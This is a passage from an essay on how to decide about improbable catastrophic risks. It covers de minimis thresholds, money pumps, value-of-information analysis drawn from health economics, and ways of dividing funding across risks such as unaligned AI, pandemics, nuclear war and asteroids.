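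The 340 cancer cases show that the first half of the dilemma is strong. The second half seems weaker, because a regulator could usefully add up a chemical's harm across the present population without predicting the next fifty years. But that sum is already an estimate of the total harm, so a regulator who has it has little need for a threshold.

*On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle* (Terje Aven and Azadeh Seif, 2022) defended the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied with *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) proposed a threshold based on how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable it is. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raised three objections, and Smith answered them with *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility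 Theory*. Smith's threshold could not be applied to a list like Ord's as it stands, because Ord rated his risks by probability.

Rethink Priorities describes a version of the slicing problem, due to Kosonen and Richard Chappell, in which an asteroid is about to destroy all life. A billion people could each launch a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent 1 in 1 billion chance of knocking the asteroid off course. If everyone launches, the chance that at least one missile succeeds is about 63 percent. But if everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, no one launches a missile and the asteroid destroys all life.

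### Safer paint and money pumps

A strict threshold can also make people indifferent between a safe option and a slightly dangerous one. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine a risk analyst ranking paints for a playground by their effect on health. One paint is harmless, and another is identical except that it can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child visits the playground is below the threshold, the analyst must rate the two paints as equally good, even though the harmless paint is never less safe and sometimes safer.

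Beckstead and Thomas consider a less strict rule, which is to ignore the extreme ends of the range of outcomes except to break ties. Someone following this rule would choose the harmless paint. But if the harmless paint cost a penny more, there would be no tie to break, and that person would choose the other paint.

Kosonen says that alternatives to fanaticism, including discounting, are vulnerable to money pumps. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have had for nothing. Ignoring chances below a threshold can create one when a loss requires two things to go wrong. Suppose someone ignores chances below one in a million and will lose $1 million if two independent faults both occur, each with a chance of 1 in 2,000. The chance of both is 1 in 4 million, which this person counts as zero. But if one fault occurs, the chance of losing the money rises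 to 1 in 2,000. The expected loss is then $500, so the person will pay $100 for protection.

Before either fault occurs, that future purchase looks like a waste. It has a 1 in 2,000 chance of costing $100, or 5 cents on average, and it prevents a loss whose risk counts as zero. So the person would pay 3 cents now to make the purchase impossible, even though declining it later would cost nothing. Someone following expected value would keep the option open, because it prevents an average loss of 25 cents. Real disasters can also develop in stages, as when an animal virus infects one person and later spreads between people. Someone who ignores risks below a threshold may then delay action until only expensive measures are left.

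Maximizing expected value is also open to a money pump, which Kosonen describes using a slightly improved version of Bernoulli's game. Any prize the player wins is finite, but a fresh game has infinite expected value. The player therefore knows that, after seeing the prize, they would pay $100 to swap it for a fresh game. To prevent that, they pay $50 beforehand to keep the prize, whatever it is, although they could have kept it for free by refusing to swap. Kosonen leaves open whether puzzles about infinite value show anything about finite choices. Because discounting can go wrong with ordinary sums, as the two faults show, the money pump against discounting seems more worrying in practice.

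### The devil's 50,000 offers

Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting discounting also has drawbacks. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one worth a hundred years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by only a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

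Any theory of risky choices must accept at least one of three unwelcome conclusions about such offers:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly smaller chance of a prize no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
- A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

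Expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Discounting is timid, especially near its threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that it would rate a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives just below the threshold no higher than a chance of creating one life just above it. Capping value also avoids recklessness, but then the value of lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty could depend on how well things once went in distant galaxies. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that treating only some small probabilities as zero doesn't solve discounting's problem, because any procedure for selecting them either gives fanatical results of its own or produces circular preferences.

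With a threshold of one in a million, the person on the deathbed would still accept about 13,800 of the devil's swaps and stop with roughly a one in a million chance of living past that night. Even with a threshold of 5 percent, they would accept a 95 percent chance of dying, and that threshold would exclude every risk in Ord's five rows except AI. A threshold high enough to prevent the trades that people find absurd would therefore also exclude risks that most people think deserve attention.

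### How improbable a disaster must be

People spend money to reduce risks of around one in a million, and Lewis thinks they are usually right to. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he puts the chance of an engine failure causing a fatal crash below one in a million per flight. Yet airliners carry more than one engine, pilots practise for engine failure in simulators, and crews plan for it before take-off. Each precaution lowers the risk by only a small fraction of one in a million. Astronomers also search for asteroids, even though Lewis puts the chance of a "planet killer" between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century.

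He accepts that some of this spending may be excessive. Finding out requires comparing its costs and benefits, and a rule that excluded such risks from the start would prevent that comparison. He allows that far smaller chances, such as 1 in 10⁶⁰, might be treated differently.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and offers that rate as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the whole human species.

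Taken literally, Price's principle requires a much lower threshold. A 1 in 10 million chance of an accident that kills all 200 people on a plane amounts to 0.00002 expected deaths. A disaster that kills 8 billion people would give the same figure if its chance were about 1 in 400 trillion. With a threshold that low, Pascal's mugging is a problem again, because someone can always claim that the stakes are larger. Price calls this objection reasonable and says any practical answer must rely on experts' judgement of the danger. He adds that the objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities that researchers give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

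Price also describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. A rule to ignore risks below 1 in 10,000 would have dismissed the danger under the managers' figure but not under the engineers'. When estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, such a rule gives whoever supplies the estimate a great deal of power over whether the risk is ignored.

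### When the error is larger than the estimate

Such disagreement is the best argument for a reliability threshold. If nobody can tell whether a risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, perhaps neither figure should influence a decision.

In a 2024 survey, people in the effective altruism movement were asked to choose between averting 1,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) for certain and a 1.5 percent chance of averting 100,000. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The long shot has the higher expected value, at 1,500 DALYs. One respondent thought the question absurd, because nobody could know that a project had a 1.5 percent chance of success. The respondent's rule of thumb was that most real-world probabilities could be off by about one percentage point. An error of that size would hardly affect the certain option, but the long shot's expected value could be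 anywhere from 500 to 2,500 DALYs.

The respondent admitted having no good justification for the rule and suggested dividing money between the options instead of treating the 1.5 percent as zero. A broader rule that ignored every probability below 1 percent would exclude nuclear war, supervolcanoes and asteroids from Ord's table.

One reply was that an error of one percentage point, equally likely in either direction, leaves the expected value unchanged because the expected benefit is proportional to the probability. If the true probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2.5 percent, the average is still 1.5 percent and the long shot still averts 1,500 DALYs on average. The respondent accepted this. The same reasoning also counts against ignoring a risk rated at 1 in 10,000. A probability can't be negative, so if that estimate is off by a full percentage point, it can only be too low, and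 counting the risk as zero means choosing the lowest possible value.

Another reply was that people know some small probabilities far more precisely than to within one percentage point. The commenter gave the examples of winning a lottery and being struck by lightning that day, and put the chance of a lightning strike at about 0.001 percent. The respondent answered that the local chance that day could be several orders of magnitude lower. At $25 for each one-in-a-million chance of death averted, the commenter's figure would justify spending $250 on lightning protection in a single day. This is a good reason not to borrow averages carelessly, but both figures are still at least a thousand times smaller than one percentage point. Errors in small probabilities are better expressed as factors than as percentage points. The respondent was concerned with figures from imperfect models, where even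 the reasoning may be flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) discusses this problem for a particle collider.

The most serious worry in the discussion was bias. A charity promoting a long shot has reason to overstate its chances, so its 1.5 percent is more likely to be too high than too low. One commenter would have cut such a figure by more than half. The expected benefit would then fall below 750 DALYs, and the certain option would be better, since the two are equal at 1 percent. But bias is only a reason to lower the estimate, and the long shot would still have some value. Bias can also make an estimate too low. The managers of a risky project may play down its danger, while a charity seeking money to prevent a disaster may exaggerate it.

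Rethink Priorities gives a more careful defence of the reliability threshold. Evidence may be too coarse to distinguish a very small probability from zero, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres is too coarse to distinguish 10.4 from 10.6. Monton calls such probabilities amorphous. Suppose that anyone who refuses Pascal's mugger might meet another mugger who offers $2 billion. Whether to refuse then depends on whether the chance of meeting the second mugger is above or below 1 in 2 billion, and nobody has evidence about that. On this view, the threshold falls where the evidence can no longer distinguish a probability from zero, so it isn't arbitrary.

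Poor evidence does not make the harm smaller, however. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point. Among 1,000 people, each substance would kill about five, but how easily investigators can detect those deaths depends on how many people would have died anyway. If nobody would have, they can identify the victims. If ten would have, they can tell that the substance caused about five of the fifteen deaths, but not which five. If a hundred would have, they cannot distinguish the five extra deaths from random variation. Lundgren and Stefánsson also note that some theorists want people to be more cautious when they are less sure of a probability, which would mean a lower threshold for uncertain risks.

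Rethink Priorities considers the asteroid the hardest case for its view. If the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million, rounding down to zero seems reckless. The organization replies that people may use any probability in the range and should choose a higher one here, because wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the Earth. This makes the choice depend on the stakes, which a threshold was meant to prevent.

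Rounding down is more reasonable when an action has a small chance of helping and a small chance of doing harm. For example, terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer the asteroid towards the Earth. If nobody can say whether that is more or less likely than the missile working as intended, the possibilities may roughly cancel out, and ignoring them all loses little. The probability of a supervolcano eruption is also uncertain, but there is no comparable chance that preparing for one would cause it. For a risk like that, weak evidence is a better reason to look for more evidence than to assume that the risk is zero.

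## The case for following expected value and studying what could change the choice

Gathering evidence takes money that could have gone towards reducing a risk, and funders have to make decisions before the results arrive. Health economists face the same problem when a new drug looks promising but unproven. Many of them choose between treatments by expected value alone, however uncertain the better treatment's advantage is. They use that uncertainty only to decide whether to pay for more research. A funder who did the same to reduce risks would spend this year's money where it is expected to do the most good, and would pay for a study only if the results could change later spending.

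### Waiting for proof has a cost

Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, argued for this approach in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999). He objected to keeping an existing treatment until a new one does better by a statistically significant margin, usually one that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time. As *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* explains, patients must get one treatment or the other, so keeping the old one is a decision too. If the old treatment is worse, patients lose as much by staying on it as they would by switching from a better treatment to a worse one.

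Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give the example of a statistician who can take either of two buses to catch a train. Based on past journeys, one bus arrives in time on an estimated 70 percent of days and the other on 67 percent. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the statistician still has to choose a bus, and taking the one with the better record is at least as sensible as tossing a coin.

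The losses from waiting can be large. Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001) studied donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*. The main trial had followed patients for only 24 weeks, so they built a model to project costs and health over about four years. They valued a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by the person's health, at $50,000. After subtracting costs, they estimated that the drug was worth $1,220 more per patient than no treatment, on average. Their model also gave a 32 percent chance that the drug was worse than no treatment, about the same as the chance Finkel gave that apple juice was riskier than peanut butter.

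A significance test would reject donepezil on those figures, even though donepezil was probably the better treatment. Claxton and colleagues estimated that about 872,000 current and future American patients stood to benefit, so rejecting it would forgo $1,064 million of net benefit, or 21,279 QALYs.

Sometimes no realistic study could produce a statistically significant result. Vickers and colleagues imagine a statistical model that helps doctors decide which men need a biopsy for prostate cancer. If doctors did a biopsy whenever the risk was at least 10 percent, the model would spare about 9 in every 100 men a biopsy in a study of 600, without missing too many dangerous cancers. If they did one whenever the risk was at least 5 percent, even a study of 250,000 men would probably fail to show a significant benefit. Tripuraneni and Perrault (2021) likewise found the 5 percent significance rule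 "far from optimal" for deciding which changes to roll out in Amazon's supply chain.

The same argument applies to risks. If a funder refuses to move money to a lower-rated risk until someone proves that the ranking is wrong, last year's budget stays in place by default, just as the old treatment does under a significance test. Unlike a patient, who needs treatment now, a foundation can keep its money and decide next year. Waiting is therefore another option to compare with the others, and its drawback is that the money reduces no risk for a year.

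Claxton and colleagues allow one exception, for options that involve unrecoverable spending or irreversible action. The decision-maker should count either against acting now. A funder might reasonably hesitate longer over building an asteroid interceptor than over renewing a one-year grant. Claxton and colleagues also accept that some decision-makers care about fairness or especially fear catastrophes. Those concerns belong in the measure of what each option achieves and are not a reason to return to significance tests.

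### What a study is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. If *v* is the good that an option does, and E[ ] means the average over everything that might be true, then

value of perfect information = E[ max *v* ] − max E[ *v* ]

The first term is the average result of learning the truth and then picking the best option. The last term is the result of picking the option that looks best today. For a study that gives only a clue, the average is over the study's possible results:

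value of imperfect information = E[ max E[ *v* | result ] ] − max E[ *v* ]

Neither value can be negative before costs, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result.

Suppose that a foundation can spend its budget on risk A or risk B. Spending it on A averts 100 units of harm. Risk B is probably minor, and then spending the budget on it averts only 1 unit. But there is a 10 percent chance that B is severe, and then the same spending averts 400. On average, spending on B averts

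0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 400 = 40.9 units,

so the foundation should choose A.

If the foundation could learn the truth about B first, then nine times in ten it would find that B is minor and avert 100 units by funding A. One time in ten it would find that B is severe and avert 400 by funding B. With perfect information, it would therefore avert 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 400 = 130 units on average, 30 more than without it. Assume that the harm averted is proportional to the money spent, and call the share of the budget spent on the study *f*. The foundation then averts 130 × (1 − *f*) units on average, which is more than the 100 it would avert without the study as long as *f* is below 30/130. It should be willing to spend up to about 23 percent of its budget on finding out.

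A realistic study is sometimes wrong. Suppose it detects a severe B 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when B is minor.

| Result | Chance of this result | Average harm averted by funding B | Best choice | Average harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 17% | 188.8 | B | 188.8 |
| Negative | 83% | 10.6 | A | 100 |

The overall average is 0.17 × 188.8 + 0.83 × 100 = 115.1 units, so this study is worth up to 15.1/115.1, or 13 percent, of the budget. The foundation should fund B after a positive result, even though the chance that B is severe is then only 47 percent and the other 53 percent of positive results are false alarms.

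Claxton and colleagues did the equivalent calculation for donepezil. When the leading option's advantage follows a normal curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*,

value of perfect information = *s* × [ φ(*m*/*s*) − (*m*/*s*) × Φ(−*m*/*s*) ]

where φ(*x*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *x*. With a mean of $1,220 and a standard deviation of $2,168, this gives about $390 per patient, or $339 million for all of them. That is the most anyone should pay for further research on the choice, since no real study removes all doubt.

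The $339 million is much less than the $1,064 million that patients would lose if doctors never prescribed the drug. It is better to adopt it and study it in use, if possible. But some trials become impossible once every patient can get the drug. Suppose doctors could get perfect information only by withholding donepezil until a trial ended. The trial would be worth the wait only if fewer than about a quarter of the patients missed out on treatment. At about a quarter, the loss to those patients would equal the gain to everyone treated later.

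### When a wide margin of error does not justify a study

If the chance that B is severe were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the same study would be worth nothing, even though funding B might avert either 1 unit or 400. In 1,000 such cases, 10 would be severe, and the study would detect 8 of them. The other 990 would be minor, but the study would raise a false alarm in 99. Funding B after a positive result would avert an average of (8 × 400 + 99 × 1)/107, or about 31 units. That is well below the 100 from A, so the foundation should fund A whatever the study finds.

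Perfect information would still be worth 3 units, or up to 2.9 percent of the budget, but this study is too weak to change the choice. B ranks above A only when the chance that B is severe reaches about 25 percent, and a single positive result raises that chance from 1 percent to only 7.5 percent.

A second study could make the first worth doing. If the errors in the two studies are independent, two positive results raise the chance that B is severe to 39 percent, and funding B then averts about 158 units on average. Doing both studies is worth up to 0.9 percent of the budget, although doing only one is worth nothing. This differs from most purchases, where the first unit does the most good.

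Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described the effect in 1984. Whitmeyer's *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that it depends on which study people choose. Even a very small study has some value if it is the most useful one of its size, but it is almost always worthless if it is the least useful. In the 1 percent case, for example, the foundation could look for a sign that appears in only a fifth of severe cases but in 1 in 1,000 minor ones. It would rarely find the sign, but finding it would raise the chance that B is severe to 67 percent. That search is worth up to 0.5 percent of the budget, while the study that caught 80 percent of severe cases was worth nothing.

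A wide margin of error justifies a study only if the study could realistically produce a result that would change the choice. In slides titled *Value of information analysis*, Claxton applied this test to the choice of whether to prescribe clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, and for how many months. His model had 27 uncertain inputs, and for 17 of them, learning the true value was worth nothing. The chance of an early death after the first attack was one of these, because twelve months of treatment remained best across the whole plausible range of that chance. Learning the drug's effect on deaths could have gained 4,433 QALYs, more than nine times as much as learning any other input.

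The donepezil model also had one input that mattered most, how long the drug kept working after the 24-week trial. Nobody had measured this, so Claxton and colleagues used estimates from 13 clinicians, which averaged 78 weeks. Learning the true duration was worth up to $270 million, compared with $38 million for learning the direct costs of care. They warned that an input with a high value is not automatically the one to study, since a long trial to measure duration might cost far more than a survey of care costs.

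### Preferring the less tested option

In *The Moral Value of Information* (2017), the philosopher Amanda Askell used this reasoning against a common preference for well-tested charities. She compares a coin that landed heads about half the time in a million tosses with a coin that nobody has tossed. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent for both. Five heads in a row would hardly change that estimate for the tested coin but could change it a lot for the untested one. Askell calls an estimate resilient if new evidence is unlikely to change it much.

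In her main example, two diseases have identical symptoms. Drugs A and B each cure a different one, and each gives a patient five more years of life on average. Drug C treats both but has had only one trial. It is equally likely to add two years or ten, so it averages six. Each treatment costs $100. A doctor going by expected value would prescribe C, but a $5,000 trial could show exactly how well it works. If it adds only two years, the doctor would switch to A or B, and each later patient would gain three years. The chance of that is 50 percent, so the trial adds an average of 1.5 years per later patient.

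The $5,000 could otherwise pay to treat 50 patients with drug C, giving them 300 years of life in total. The trial therefore does more good than treatment if it informs the care of more than 200 later patients. A further trial of A or B would teach doctors almost nothing, because they already know how well those drugs work.

Askell concludes that if two options have the same expected value, people should generally prefer to invest in the one with less evidence, because they also learn something from it. She thinks exploring is most worthwhile when an option has a high but uncertain expected value, when people can use what they learn many times, and when information is easy to get and delay does little harm. Delay would be too harmful for someone standing in front of a speeding car, who should move without gathering more data.

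Her conclusion applies less often than it may seem, because a lack of evidence usually affects the expected value too. Askell (2019), in *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, notes that a sceptic may need substantial evidence before expecting any intervention to do much better than nothing. A low-rated risk also starts at a disadvantage. In the first version of the example above, the uncertainty about B was a reason to study it but not to fund it.

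A funder also learns less about a risk by spending on it than a doctor learns about a drug by prescribing it. A doctor who prescribes drug C sees how long the patients live. A foundation that pays for nuclear diplomacy for ten years and sees no war learns very little about whether the chance of war was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. To learn more, it would usually have to pay for research separately.

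### Asteroids, comets and a year's supply of food

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, applied the value of information to global catastrophic risks, which could severely damage or destroy civilisation. He compared tracking and deflecting asteroids for 30 years, at a cost of $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone on Earth, at a cost of $1.8 trillion. Stored food could help after a nuclear war or an impact by a dark comet that telescopes had missed, while the asteroid programme would help with neither.

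Barrett gave each risk and each remedy a range of possible values and drew 10,000 random combinations. When he left out nuclear war, asteroid tracking was more cost-effective than food storage in 99.9 percent of them. When he included it, food storage was more cost-effective in 80 percent. Adding one risk to the comparison reversed the choice without any new research.

Perfect information was worth $2 billion with nuclear war included and $400 million without it. The $400 million is surprisingly high for research with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the choice. It is probably that high because a different choice would redirect spending on the scale of $1.8 trillion. A small chance of changing a big enough decision can therefore justify an expensive study.

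Barrett deliberately used simple inputs and assumed an unlimited budget. He describes his figures as upper limits. To cover more risks, he suggests starting with a rough model of all of them, then adding detail where better information would be worth most.

### Dividing a research budget

A funder with many uncertain risks also has to divide its research money among them. Engineers meet a similar problem when they compare designs by computer simulation. Each run gives a noisy result, and they can afford only a limited number of runs. One solution, optimal computing budget allocation, tries to maximise the chance of picking the design that is really the best. Kris Yotam's wiki, in *Optimal computing budget allocation*, gives the rule for any two designs *i* and *j* that are behind the current leader:

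*N*ᵢ / *N*ⱼ = (*s*ᵢ/*d*ᵢ)² / (*s*ⱼ/*d*ⱼ)²

Here *N* is the number of runs, *s* is the error of a single run and *d* is the design's distance behind the leader. A design needs four times as many runs if its error doubles, and a quarter as many if its distance doubles. The leader also needs runs, because every comparison involves it. Its number of runs is its own error multiplied by √Σ(*N*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ)², summed over all its rivals.

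TH Köln's *OCBA* reproduces an example from a textbook by Chun-Hung Chen and Loo Hay Lee. Five designs have average scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where lower is better, and the rule gives them 11, 9, 19, 9 and 2 of the 50 runs. The third design gets the most because its results are three times as noisy as those of the top two.

The same rule can divide research among four of the risks in Ord's table. The errors are assumed values on a log10 scale, where 1 means a factor of ten.

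| Risk | Log10 of estimate | Assumed error | Distance from leader | (Error/distance)² | Share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | −1 | 1 | – | – | 45% |
| Engineered pandemics | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 44% |
| Nuclear war | −3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | −6 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.0016 | 0.02% |

Nuclear war gets a ninth of the money, despite a rating a hundred times lower than AI's, because its estimate could be so far off. Asteroids get less than $2,000 of a $10 million research budget because their rating is both low and fairly precise. If their error were 2, as it is for nuclear war, they would get 1.7 percent, or about $170,000.

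The rule assumes that people can measure every risk repeatedly, at the same cost each time and without bias, so that four times as many measurements halve the error. Risk research seldom meets these conditions. *Risk & Decision Analysis*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Barrett co-founded, points out that global catastrophes lack historical precedent and empirical data. A funder could ask a hundred experts instead of ten, but the larger group would still share any mistake common in the field.

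The cost of research also varies between risks. A search of the sky largely settled the risk from the biggest asteroids, but no comparable survey could settle how likely people are to lose control of AI. In the formula, *s* is the noise in each measurement, whereas a margin of error describes how uncertain people are now. A very uncertain risk can therefore still be easy to settle with one good measurement. The shares in the table are better as a rough guide to where research might change the ranking than as a budget.

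A funder wants to limit the loss from a wrong choice more than to pick the right leader, because confusing two almost equal risks does little harm. Chen helped develop a version of the rule that minimises the average loss. A funder also shouldn't always research every risk. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* finds that when many options look identical, it is often better to ignore some of them than to measure them all a little. Small studies of every risk, like the single study of B, might each be too weak to change any decision.

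Work on online experiments gives a reason to spread research more widely in some cases. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) asked in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* how a company should test new ideas on a limited number of users. They found that a few large experiments work best if most ideas are about equally good, but many small ones are better if most of the gains come from rare, enormous successes. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) repeats this result. Azevedo and colleagues explained in an earlier version of their paper that small samples are enough to detect the big successes.

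Low-rated risks may resemble those ideas in that most really are minor and a few are far worse than anyone thought. But a badly underestimated risk is harder to detect. If a website change doubles sales, the effect will show up quickly, whereas a decade without a disaster is almost equally likely whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 per century. Running many small studies makes sense only for risks where a small study could find something, such as an overlooked mechanism or an arithmetical mistake in the original estimate.

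### Weak studies and guessed probabilities

Critics can object that studies seldom settle questions about rare catastrophes. In the earlier example, B had a 10 percent chance of being severe, and the study was worth 13 percent of the budget. If the study detects a severe B only 60 percent of the time and gives false alarms 30 percent of the time, even a positive result leaves B at about 74 units, still below A. The study is then worth nothing because it can't change the choice. Research on nuclear war or AI could plausibly be no more accurate than this.

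Research can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Vickers and colleagues note that people used calls for further research to avoid curbs on tobacco and pollution. Claxton's approach partly guards against this, since people who follow it act on the best estimate while the research goes on. Vickers and colleagues also point out that money for medical research is limited, so more work on one question means less on another.

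Even a good study is wasted if nobody will act on it, and useful research requires more patients when doctors demand statistical significance before acting. Claxton's slides describe a trial of steroids for head injuries that ended early after enrolling 10,060 patients. His analysis suggested that a smaller trial could have reported sooner and saved more lives. But the best trial size was larger if doctors would change their practice only after a result that chance alone would produce less than 1 percent of the time.

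According to the slides, the method spread slowly. Britain's health advisory body, NICE, recommended it in 2004 and 2008 but could not commission research itself, and its advice had limited influence on those who could. Claxton called the method a solution for decision-makers "who didn't think they had a problem". In its submission to REF 2021, a national assessment of British university research, York said its work had fundamentally changed how people describe uncertainty about health technologies and use it in decisions, though a university has every reason to present its influence favourably there. A foundation that both funds projects and commissions research would at least not depend on others to commission it, as NICE did.

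A deeper objection is that the calculation needs a probability that the rating is badly wrong, and that probability is itself a guess. In *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, GCRI's other co-founder supports this kind of analysis in principle but sees difficulties applying it to global catastrophes. Claxton and colleagues reply that people who refuse to guess still make assumptions. Someone who ignores the clinicians' views on donepezil because they are speculative must still assume something about what happens after 24 weeks, and the assumption that the drug stops working then has no better evidence behind it. Claxton is blunter in a slide presentation: "just pick your prior – you will (implicitly) anyway!"

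That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks they can avoid guessing, but the guesses may still be inaccurate. Stevenson, Tappenden and Squires warn that analysts may underestimate the uncertainty in decisions about health spending, which would make research look less valuable than it is. Researchers who want a grant have an incentive to overstate it, because a larger chance that the rating is wrong makes their study look more useful.

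It helps that the guess need not be precise. In the example, call the chance that B is severe *p*. With the original study, a correct alarm gains 300 units and happens with probability 0.8*p*. A false alarm loses 99 units and happens with probability 0.1 × (1 − *p*). The value of the study is therefore

240*p* − 9.9 × (1 − *p*) units,

which is positive when *p* is above about 4 percent. The study is worth most when A and B are level, at a chance of about 25 percent, where it could justify a third of the budget. To decide whether the study has any value, the foundation only needs to know which side of 4 percent it is on.

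People may find it hard to agree on the chance that a poorly understood risk like B has been rated far too low. Someone who puts that chance at 1 percent will see the study as a waste, while someone who puts it at 10 percent will gladly spend a tenth of the budget on it. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how often ratings like B's have turned out to be far too low.

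## The case for keeping some effort on every serious risk

A foundation that cannot settle how likely B is to be severe could fund work on both risks. The blogger titotal thinks it unreasonable to back only one. Others defend splitting the money because they think the first dollars spent on a risk achieve more than later ones, because they distrust the probabilities, or because they see no single right way to compare the good that different projects do. These reasons lead to very different budgets, some of which leave a low-rated risk with almost nothing.

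### Shares in proportion to the ratings

Symms's comparison with loans assumed that every dollar spent on a risk does as much good as the one before. Suppose instead that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the money spent. Each doubling of the money then adds the same benefit, and the next dollar does half as much good as it did before the doubling. If *r* is a risk's rating and *x* is the money spent on it, the total benefit is

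*r*₁ ln *x*₁ + *r*₂ ln *x*₂ + …

and the next dollar spent on a risk does *r*/*x* of good. If that figure is higher for one risk than for another, moving a dollar to it helps. The best split makes *r*/*x* the same for every risk, so each risk's share of the money is proportional to its rating.

Ord rated the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000. If the three risks are equally easy to reduce and effort is divided in proportion to their size, their shares are 74.4, 24.8 and 0.7 percent. If the true risk of nuclear war were ten times Ord's figure, its share should be 7 percent.

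An error of that size reduces the good done by the whole budget fairly little. A funder who kept the original split would do as much good as one who divided a 9 percent smaller budget in the right proportions. Work on nuclear war would get only about a tenth of the money it should, but that money would pay for the most useful part of the work.

The formula assumes that every risk deserves some money, so it cannot be used to show this. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, leaving any risk unfunded counts as an infinite loss, however small the risk. In reality the first dollar spent on a risk does a finite amount of good, and if the risk is rated low enough, even that dollar could be better spent elsewhere.

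As in the equal-returns case, a funder who is unsure of the ratings can use the average of each *r*. Someone who maximizes expected value can therefore accept this argument for spreading money without being especially cautious about uncertainty.

### How fast returns fall

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many problems, where people tend to solve the easy and valuable ones first. He pointed out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States had grown roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. He allowed that the shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain this pattern.

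He also expected returns to be higher than the law predicts early in a field and lower late in it. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields. In mature fields their number grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors, but in new fields it grew with the square root, which is faster.

Estimates from philanthropy also suggest that returns fall more slowly than the logarithm implies. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, treated returns to grants as logarithmic by default, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. But in 2021 it assumed a slower decline for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. Under that assumption, the next dollar still does 77 percent as much good after spending doubles. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* argues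 that returns fall more slowly than logarithmically for most causes.

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. But he saw little sign of diminishing returns in cash transfers to the global poor.

These differences matter a lot for a low-rated risk. If the good done by the next dollar is proportional to *x*⁻ᵏ, the best shares are proportional to *r* to the power 1/*k*. The logarithmic case is *k* = 1, and Karnofsky's guess corresponds to *k* ≈ 0.7.

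| How returns fall | Good done by the next dollar after spending doubles | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Nuclear war if underrated tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the GiveWell model (*k* = 0.375) | 77% | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0.0004% | 0.2% |
| Square root (*k* = 0.5) | 71% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
| Karnofsky's guess (*k* ≈ 0.7) | 62% | 82.7% | 17.2% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Logarithmic (*k* = 1) | 50% | 74.4% | 24.8% | 0.7% | 7.0% |

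Of a $10 million budget, nuclear war would get about $74,000 in the logarithmic case and $44 in the GiveWell case. Diminishing returns are a good reason to fund pandemics as well as AI, but they justify little spending on a risk rated a hundred times lower than the top one.

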